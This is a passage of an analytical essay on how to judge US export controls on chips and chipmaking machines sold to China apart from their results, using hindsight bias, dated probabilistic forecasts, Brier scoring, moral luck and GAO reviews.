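The defence that a forecast's conditions were not met is strongest if the forecaster wrote them down beforehand and outsiders can check whether they were met. Khan's forecast about 90-nanometre chips meets both requirements, since he made it conditional on a joint embargo that never came about.

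The committee chairs blamed bad enforcement only after the phone appeared. They had a point, because the 2020 rule on SMIC let many machines through. But bad enforcement is a better excuse for the idea of export controls than for the policy. If controls work only with stricter enforcement than any government achieves, their supporters should expect the results of ordinary enforcement. Brookings, by contrast, stated in advance that its advice depended on a plateau in AI progress. The argument is defensible, but the advice still turned out badly by its own standard.

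People sometimes have good reason to prepare for something they think unlikely. For example, someone might put the chance of decisive AI coming early at 30 per cent, and think the controls would do three times as much good in that case as harm if it came late. They would support the controls while expecting AI to come late. If it did come late, they could fairly call their support "the right mistake", provided they had recorded both estimates beforehand, since anyone can choose estimates afterwards that justify the decision.

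Rasser and Wolf named their risk before the rule's outcome was known, but they did not estimate its size. Huang's statement implies that selling chips would be a minor mistake even if the fears about Chinese hackers were justified. That holds only if more compute adds little to hacking, a premise ChinaTalk disputes.

Calling a mistake reasonable does not excuse everything about it. The political scientist Robert Jervis studied the American intelligence agencies' wrong judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He concluded that the judgment was reasonable as well as wrong, but he did not excuse the agencies, according to a passage by Tetlock and Dan Gardner quoted in Bet On It's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*.

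### When "just wait" cannot fail

Supporters of the controls can say that the benefit will appear when decisive AI arrives, and critics can say that the harm will appear after the crossing date. Both may be right, and patience is reasonable because refusing to sell China a machine takes a long time to weaken its AI systems. But unless each side gives a date for its prediction, no observation could count against either. Supporters can read each Chinese failure as a sign that the controls are working and each success as a sign that they should be stricter, while critics can read each success as the backlash and each failure as a sign that the backlash is still to come.

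Even a forecast without a date should become less convincing as time passes. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Chinese fabs will one day make AI chips in volume on Chinese lithography machines, and that if this happens it is equally likely to begin in any of the next 20 years. If it has not happened after ten years, half of those chances have gone, and the critic's confidence should be

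(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3) ≈ 54 per cent.

After 15 years, the critic's confidence should be about 37 per cent. A critic who is still 70 per cent confident after ten years must have learned something encouraging about Chinese machines or pushed back the forecast date without saying so. The same calculation applies to a supporter who is 70 per cent confident that decisive AI will arrive within 20 years.

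Daily Speculations, a blog, quotes Tetlock's proposal that people in policy debates should state their beliefs as probabilities, keep track of how well they do and honour their "reputational bets". A useful bet has to be about something on which the two sides disagree. Rising sales of Chinese etching tools would settle nothing, because both sides expect them. These are examples of bets that could settle something, with dates chosen for illustration:

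| Claim | Evidence that would count against it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter: bans on machines will hold China back into the 2030s | Chinese fabs make AI chips in volume on Chinese immersion machines | End of 2030 |
| Supporter: more compute brings a large advantage | America still has ten times China's compute but is no further ahead in building or using AI | End of 2030 |
| Critic: the controls are creating a strong rival to Nvidia | Huawei still cannot meet demand in China and exports few AI chips | End of 2030 |
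| Critic: the controls are creating a rival to ASML | Chinese fabs still make nearly all their advanced chips on ASML machines | End of 2035 |

Each of these would make one account of the controls more likely than the other, though none would prove that the controls caused the result. Suppose the critic gives a 70 per cent chance that Chinese fabs will make AI chips in volume on Chinese machines by the deadline, and the supporter gives 20 per cent. A reader who starts out trusting both equally should put the probability of the critic's account at 78 per cent if the fabs succeed, and that of the supporter's at 73 per cent if they do not.

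Hogan's warning about 5-nanometre chips came close to a commitment of this kind, though it had no deadline.

### What reduces the bias

Warnings do not help much. When Fischhoff told participants to ignore the ending, the average effect fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference small enough to be chance. Baron and Hershey concluded from their study of students that understanding outcome bias is not enough to remove it.

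Asking people how the result could have been different works better. Paul Slovic and Fischhoff tested this in 1977 with the results of scientific experiments. People who had learned a first result were more confident that it would recur than people who had only considered the possible results. Asking them to explain how the opposite result could have happened reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of the bias, with 608 participants and a d of 0.40, but not of the remedy. *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts* (Weber, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) also reports that methods of reducing bias have worked in various areas.

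For the chip controls, this exercise would mean explaining how SMIC made the Mate 60's processor, then using the same facts to explain why it might have failed to do so in time. SMIC had the machines and a process for simple chips, but a phone processor is much harder to make, and SMIC's yields were poor. If both explanations sound convincing, the result was less predictable than it now seems.

Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study that reduced outcome bias by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before people gave their ratings. Baron and Hershey similarly suggest reanalysing a decision that turned out badly from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. Someone judging the October 2022 rule could start with BIS's stated reasons and what people knew about SMIC in September 2022, and only then consider the phone.

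Written forecasts remove the part of hindsight bias that comes from memory, because nobody has to recall what they expected. But they do not stop anyone from using the four defences, so a forecast should also state its conditions, its deadline and how serious each kind of error would be. A policy's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would happen without it, so the forecast needs a number for each case. Before Congress votes on the MATCH Act, a supporter and a critic could each write down how many AI chips they expect Chinese fabs to make in 2032 with the act and without it. Only one number in each pair could be checked, but comparing it with the other would show how much the forecaster thought the act would change.

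## Judging the decision apart from its result

To judge a decision fairly, we have to work out what the people who made it could have known and what else they could have done. Baron and Hershey point out that only a clairvoyant decision-maker could have used the result to make a better decision. For the chip controls, the two relevant dates are June 2019, when the Dutch licence for the EUV machine lapsed, and October 2022, when BIS issued its rule. The later changes are separate decisions by people who knew more.

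### The choice in 2019

By June 2019 it was public that China wanted its own EUV machines, because the 2015 roadmap set a date for them. It was also clear that China found lithography hard, since SMEE had sold almost nothing after its 2011 prototype. TSMC had begun making 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines in 2018, so nobody could reasonably have expected the loss of one EUV machine to stop SMIC from doing the same, only to make later generations harder to produce.

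Outsiders still don't know what was in the classified intelligence report that White House officials showed Mark Rutte. The best public estimate, Khan's sceptical forecast, came six months too late to inform the decision. His brief was about AI chips, so some analysts already connected lithography with AI. But nobody in 2019 could have counted on the AI boom that began in late 2022, and praising the officials for foreseeing it probably gives them credit for luck.

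The Dutch could have renewed the licence, refused it and left everything else on sale, or refused it and also restricted the immersion machines that TSMC had used. Refusing looks right given what people knew then. It cost ASML a sale, but the Dutch could have granted a licence a year later if the worry had passed. They could not easily have got a delivered machine back.

Leaving the immersion machines on sale is harder to defend, because the evidence that they could make 7-nanometre chips was already public. Washington may have had no choice, though. According to Rasser and Wolf, the Dutch government still disagreed with the Americans in late 2022 about where to set the threshold for logic chips. Leaving the machines on sale counts against American officials only if they could have persuaded the Dutch to restrict them.

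### The choice in October 2022

BIS began drafting the October rule in the spring of 2022, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a 2024 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). BIS used public comments from 2018 and information that the National Security Council had sent it in January. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, almost eight weeks after the rule came out. Rasser and Wolf's defence of the rule appeared two weeks after that release and does not mention ChatGPT.

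Officials knew that training compute was doubling about every ten months. If the trend continued for three years, a leading model would need about 12 times (2^3.6) as much compute. They also knew that SMIC had a 7-nanometre-class process for simple chips, and that Nvidia was about to release the H100, a much better chip than any on sale.

| Option in October 2022 | Argument for it then | Argument against it then |
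|---|---|---|
| No new controls | American firms keep their Chinese sales, and Beijing has less reason to replace them | SMIC and Nvidia's Chinese customers were both about to move up a generation |
| Wait until AI needs more compute | A later ban might hurt more | Nobody could say when the best moment would come, and China would keep buying |
| Wait for the Dutch and Japanese | No foreign firm could fill the gap | More than 20 months of talks had produced no agreement |
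| Act alone and then persuade the allies | The rule works at once on American goods | Tokyo Electron and ASM International could offer substitutes within months |

The best alternative to acting first was to wait for the allies. Rasser and Wolf report that Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, expected a deal soon, while Gina Raimondo thought it might take up to nine months. The Japanese controls began about nine and a half months after the American rule, and the Dutch ones about eleven. If Washington had waited for them, Chinese fabs could have bought American tools for most of another year, as well as the Dutch and Japanese tools they did buy. The allies might also have taken longer to act, since Rasser and Wolf thought that restricting American companies first showed them that Washington was ready to bear some of the cost.

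Acting in October 2022 was therefore a reasonable choice, and probably the best one available, whether or not ChatGPT had followed. But some of the rule's weaknesses were visible at the time. About a month after BIS issued the rule, Nvidia announced the A800, which computed about as fast as its best older chip but exchanged data with other chips just slowly enough to stay legal to export. Rasser and Wolf noted that chips of this kind might be able to train leading models. DeepSeek later succeeded with a stock of chips that included the similar H800, which suggested that they could.

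They also noted that neither American nor allied rules stopped Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. They gave this as a reason not to wait, since China might escape a later ban by renting. But China might escape the rule they were defending in the same way, so the point is just as good an argument against that rule.

The rule's aim of freezing Chinese logic chips at 16/14 nanometres was also already doubtful, because Jones had forecast further progress at SMIC a month earlier. Officials who read his forecast could have known that the freeze would probably fail, so it is fair to count this against the rule's design without relying on the Mate 60.

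### Controls that officials can change

The government can tighten a control or drop it, and this should affect whether adopting it was a good idea in the first place. An invented example shows how much. Suppose officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that a control will bring a benefit of 10 units and a 60 per cent chance that it will do 8 units of harm. If they could never withdraw it, the expected value would be

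0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.8,

and they should not adopt it. Now suppose that after two years they will know which case they are in, and that dropping a harmful control at that point limits the harm to 3. The expected value becomes

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = +2.2,

so the same officials with the same doubts should go ahead.

This works only if dropping the control undoes most of the harm. Chinese companies that have spent two years building replacements will not abandon them when foreign goods return. If the harm is still 7 units after the control ends, the expected value is −0.2, and adopting the control is again a mistake. The expected value is zero when the remaining harm is about 6.7 units.

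Reversing an export control can achieve little. Washington approved sales of the H200 chip to China, but Beijing resisted them. When one government drops a control, the other may still resist the sales to protect the domestic industry that the control helped create.

Officials also have to find out in time whether a control is doing harm. A chip ban affects Chinese AI within one to two years, so they can learn from it fairly soon. A ban on chipmaking machines takes four to six years to have an effect, and by then China has already made its investment. Being able to change course is therefore worth more for chip bans than for machine bans.

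Doing nothing has permanent effects too. Washington could have waited until 2027 instead of 2022 to tighten the rules on immersion machines, but it could not have recalled the hundreds that Chinese fabs had bought by then. This was a reason to refuse to sell the EUV machine, since a refused machine can still be sold later. But the refusal may also have convinced Chinese firms that foreign suppliers were unreliable, and no later licence could undo that.

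Each revision should be judged separately, because officials knew more each time. Those who tightened the rule in October 2023 had seen ChatGPT and the Mate 60, and those who approved the H200 had also seen DeepSeek's R1. If the H200 sales turn out to have been a mistake, that is no evidence against the officials of 2022. Nor would good results show that the 2022 ban was wrong, since a ban can be useful for three years and then stop being useful.

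It is sometimes hard to tell whether the government has dropped a control. The second Trump administration said it was abandoning the Biden-era rule that set tiers of access to AI chips. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule is still legally in effect and BIS is just not enforcing it, so careful exporters should keep checking their sales against it. The rule may therefore still deter some companies, but only among those that choose to obey it.

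The MATCH Act would make it harder to change course, because no later president could withdraw its controls without Congress. Even if it became law this month, it would not affect Chinese AI until the end of 2030 at the earliest. It would lapse after five years, so Congress would have at most a year of evidence about its main effect when deciding whether to renew it.

### When a result is evidence about a decision

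Baron and Hershey sort information by who has it. Some facts are available to both the decision-maker and the person judging, such as TSMC's production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Others, such as the result, are available only to the judge. The decision-maker may also have known things that the judge does not, and then the result can be a clue to what they were.

Because outsiders cannot read the intelligence report behind the EUV refusal, the result can change their confidence in the officials' judgment, and they can use Bayes' rule to calculate by how much. If Washington published the report, historians could compare the officials' reasoning with the evidence directly and would learn much less from the result.

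Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that the officials judged the difficulty of lithography correctly, meaning that their expectations fitted the evidence they had. The person thinks that Chinese fabs have a 15 per cent chance of making chips in volume on their own EUV machines by 2030 if the officials were right, and a 50 per cent chance if they were not. If it happens, the person's confidence should fall to

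(0.6 × 0.15) / (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 31 per cent.

That is a large change, and it comes from the gap between 15 and 50. Someone else might think that Chinese success depends mostly on things that no official could have foreseen in 2019, such as AI tools that speed up engineering. They might put the chances at 30 per cent if the officials were right and 40 per cent if they were not. Seeing the same machines, they should lower their confidence only to

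(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 53 per cent.

| Chance of volume Chinese EUV by 2030 if officials were right / wrong | Confidence now | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% / 50% | 60% | 31% | 72% |
| 30% / 40% | 60% | 53% | 64% |

Neither person should be certain that the officials were wrong, since an event correctly given a 15 per cent chance still happens about one time in seven. Both also need to write down their percentages before 2030, because hindsight bias would probably push them towards whatever the result seems to prove.

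A series of results is much more informative than one. A second, independent surprise with the same probabilities of 15 and 50 per cent would lower confidence from 31 to about 12 per cent. But surprises about lithography are seldom independent. If Chinese engineers master immersion machines sooner than expected, they are also more likely to master EUV, so the two successes should count for less than two independent ones.

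Even if the officials were wrong about lithography, that alone would not make the refusal a bad decision either, because they might still have put the chance of decisive AI arriving before the crossing date above the break-even probability.

### Moral luck

Most people accept that we should judge others only for what they could control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls this the Control Principle. In 1976 the philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel argued that our actual judgments do not follow it, and their arguments are the best case for judging a decision by its result.

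Williams used a simplified version of the life of Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family in poverty and goes to a South Sea island, hoping to become a great painter. Gauguin cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed. Williams concluded that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*).

Williams thought that different kinds of failure count differently. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, explains the difference with a shipwreck. If Gauguin's ship sinks on the way, he never gets to test his talent, so he is neither justified nor proved wrong. If he arrives, paints for years and turns out not to be good enough, the failure is his own and he was unjustified.

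The same distinction applies to the chip controls. If Chinese engineers built good EUV machines while the controls were fully in force, the strategy itself would have failed. If a later president sold China everything before the controls had time to work, the failure would be more like Gauguin's shipwreck, which came from outside his project. If allies refused to join, that would count as a failure of the strategy, because Washington's plan needed them from the start.

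The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Williams's argument weak because whether Gauguin was justified depends on what he had reason to believe when he left, given evidence such as whether anybody thought he could paint. If he had never held a brush and merely felt that he had greatness in him, success would not make the choice rational. The encyclopedia allows that the result may sometimes be our only evidence about the original choice, but the result doesn't make that choice any better or worse.

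That objection seems right about the quality of a decision, but Nagel's argument is harder to answer because it concerns what a person has done. His examples in *Moral Luck* include political choices, such as Neville Chamberlain's signing of the Munich agreement in 1938. If Hitler had died after occupying the Sudetenland, Nagel writes, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, but his name would not stand for a great moral disaster.

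Nagel also observes that people can state such verdicts in advance. Someone who starts a violent revolution knows that failure will make them responsible for pointless suffering and that success will justify them. The verdict depends on the result, but the standard doesn't change afterwards. Nagel does not fully accept this, because ignoring later events and judging only the choice also seems rational to him. He thinks we have no satisfactory solution.

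Governments have a further reason to take results seriously. Their decisions impose costs on people who did not make them, such as the American suppliers whose market value fell after export controls hit their Chinese customers. Even if the original decision was reasonable, a government can owe help to those who lost money, or owe the country a change of policy.

Nagel suggests that in cases of negligence, blame is roughly the fault multiplied by the harm. If an official neglects to check a shell company's orders, the negligence is the same whether the company then obtains 2,000 AI chips or two million, but most people would blame the official far more in the second case. By the same formula, a government that was not at fault deserves no blame, however badly things went, though it may still have to repair the damage.

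### Making officials answer for results

Baron and Hershey accept that judging by results makes sense when decision-makers know much more than their judges and have reasons to mislead them. Export controls are a clear case, because officials can classify the evidence. Punishing bad results more severely can also set a clearer precedent, since outsiders rarely know how careful an official was.

Psychological evidence is mixed on whether judging decisions apart from their results improves them. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments comparing people who had to justify how they reached a judgment with people who had to answer for its accuracy. Justifying the method helped with simple tasks but not with complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Chip controls are closer to the complex tasks,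 since one more lithography machine is of little use to a fab that lacks memory or etching tools.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to different kinds of accountability. They found that answering for results had long-run benefits. But forecasters in such a tournament can learn from their early mistakes. The October 2022 equipment rules take at least four years to affect Chinese AI, and the administration that wrote them left office in January 2025, so voters or Congress would be holding people who did not write the rules responsible for them.

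Officials who expect to be judged by results might also favour controls with quick, visible effects, such as a chip ban, over slower ones that do more good. It seems better to judge officials on their reasoning and hold the government as an institution responsible for responding to what happens.

### A procedure for judging

Judging the decision apart from its result is much easier if officials record the control's aim before it takes effect, along with how to measure progress towards that aim, what would count as failure, and which alternative policy they are comparing the control with. For example, BIS could write that a ban on a certain chip should leave Chinese companies with at least 30 per cent less compute after two years than they would have had if sales had been allowed under licence.

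They would also record dated forecasts with probabilities, some of them conditional on the policy, and an outside body would score them. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose an official gives a 15 per cent probability to China having EUV lithography in volume production by 2030, and a critic gives it 50 per cent. The critic scores 0.25 either way, while the official scores about 0.02 if it doesn't happen and 0.72 if it does.

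| | Official's score | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Volume Chinese EUV by 2030 | (0.15 − 1)² ≈ 0.72 | (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 |
| No volume Chinese EUV by 2030 | (0.15 − 0)² ≈ 0.02 | (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 |

A score on one question is little evidence of who forecasts better, but an average over 20 or 30 questions is good evidence. If a forecast depends on Congress passing the MATCH Act, the scorer counts it only if the act passes.

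Accurate forecasts are useful only if they lead to better choices. In *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2019) score forecasting methods by the advice they give. They used four methods to recommend which Moroccan children's families should receive payments for school attendance, relying partly on an earlier experiment in Mexico, and then checked the advice against an experiment in Morocco. Comparisons between two methods depended only on the cases where their advice differed. Preliminary results favoured a simple extrapolation from Mexico and an elaborate model of how families make choices, though the two gave fairly different recommendations.

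Nobody can run such an experiment on the chip controls, but the outside body could still give most weight to forecasts that would lead a supporter and a critic to vote differently.

The reviewers would then give provisional verdicts on dates fixed in advance, so that they could not pick a convenient moment or wait for a scandal. Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. After the Mate 60, the House committee chairs took about two weeks to demand a much stricter policy. Given the delays, the first verdict on a chip ban could come after two years and on a machine ban after six, with another about every four years. The first verdict on the October 2022 equipment rules would be due in late 2028.

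In each verdict, reviewers would judge design, enforcement and luck separately. Suppose officials forecast that a ban would cut China's supply of AI chips by 50 units a year, but it cuts supply by only 20. Reviewers might trace 12 units of the 30-unit shortfall to chips just under the legal limit, which is a fault of design. They might trace another 10 to smuggling, which is a matter of enforcement, and the last 8 to bad luck, because Chinese output rose in a way no reasonable forecaster expected.

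Under this scheme, the 2020 policy that restricted only goods "uniquely required" for advanced chips belongs under design, and the two million chips that a shell company obtained from TSMC for Huawei belong mainly under enforcement. ChatGPT's release was good luck for officials who wanted to slow Chinese AI, because it raised the value of the compute they had just restricted.

The marks cannot be entirely separate. A rule that BIS lacks the staff to enforce is badly designed, and if BIS had set a lower limit, some buyers of legal chips would have turned to smugglers. Officials will also be tempted to blame every failure on luck. The written forecasts limit this, since officials can hardly call an event a freak accident if its forecast probability was 40 per cent.

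### What official reviews cover

American auditors have asked for parts of this procedure for more than 20 years. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that China's chipmaking had been seven to ten years behind America's in 1986 and was by then at most two years behind. GAO also found that agencies had not analysed whether China could buy the same equipment elsewhere, or how the exports together affected American security. It told the Commerce Department to assess both. In May 2006 the department reported that it had not started any assessments, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

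The problem is wider than chips. GAO's *Economic Sanctions* (2019) found that agencies had studied the effects of sanctions on other countries' economies but had not determined whether sanctions work, and that no rule required them to.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*, senators asked GAO to study the effectiveness of the October 2022 rule, including cooperation with allies and the effect on American companies. GAO's December 2024 report describes how BIS wrote the rules and how companies tried to comply with them, drawing on 145 public comments and interviews with four chip companies, two industry associations and a lawyer. But GAO wrote, "We did not assess effectiveness of the rules in achieving their objectives."

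The report still helps in grading the design of the controls. Companies told GAO that the rules were so complex that two engineers could read the same passage in completely different ways. GAO also explains that BIS enforced the rules before the public could comment, partly to prevent stockpiling. GAO's June 2025 review of BIS's resources, staffing plans and sharing of information on export licences would help in grading enforcement.

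The most complete official model for such an evaluation is GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025). GAO read nearly 300 press releases and other documents to find out what the agencies were trying to achieve, and found no clear objectives with measurable targets. It then compared Russia's growth with that of a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that followed the same path as Russia before 2022, to estimate how Russia would have grown without the war and the sanctions. Russia's growth in 2022 was about 6 percentage points lower than this estimate. In 2023 and 2024 the difference was not statistically significant.

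An economy that loses 6 points of growth in one year and then grows normally stays about 6 per cent smaller than it would have been, so normal growth in later years doesn't mean that the measures stopped working. GAO's method cannot separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the invasion. It would be even harder to apply to Chinese chipmaking, because no mix of other countries' chip industries resembles China's.

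GAO recommended that the State, Treasury and Commerce Departments set targets for the Russia measures and assess their progress. Commerce and Treasury agreed, and State agreed in part. As of June 2026, GAO still listed all of these recommendations as open.

Congress may require a review of the chip controls. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026) would give the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days to report on every American chip control on China, and would require it to publish an unclassified version. The bureau would have to state each control's original aim, its effects on American companies and on China's military, chipmaking and AI, and whether it has been and remains effective. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April. In June its sponsor, Representative Greg Stanton, offered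 the same requirement as an amendment to a larger bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

Another bill would commission a report on China's AI capabilities. The committee approved the bill 47 to 0 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The report could supply useful measurements, but it would not by itself show what the controls had changed.

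| Step | What official reviews do |
|---|---|
| Aims and thresholds beforehand | BIS published chip thresholds in 2022. GAO found no measurable targets for the Russia controls. |
| Comparison with an alternative | GAO estimated one for Russia's economy. Stanton's bill asks for effects but names no alternative. |
| Dated forecasts with scores | None in GAO's reviews of the chip rules or the Russia measures, or in Stanton's bill. |
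| Verdicts at fixed dates | Stanton's bill requires one report. |
| Separate marks | GAO has reviewed rule-writing and BIS's resources separately. Nobody has tried to measure luck. |

The best feature of Stanton's bill is that it requires the report to state the controls' original aim, which would make it harder to replace a failed aim with an easier one. The bill's weakness is that the intelligence bureau would have to coordinate the report with the head of BIS, who runs the controls. The bill also declares in its opening section that the controls are critical to American security, before anyone has assessed them. GAO would be more independent, but it would need an explicit instruction to judge effectiveness and a date for repeating the assessment.
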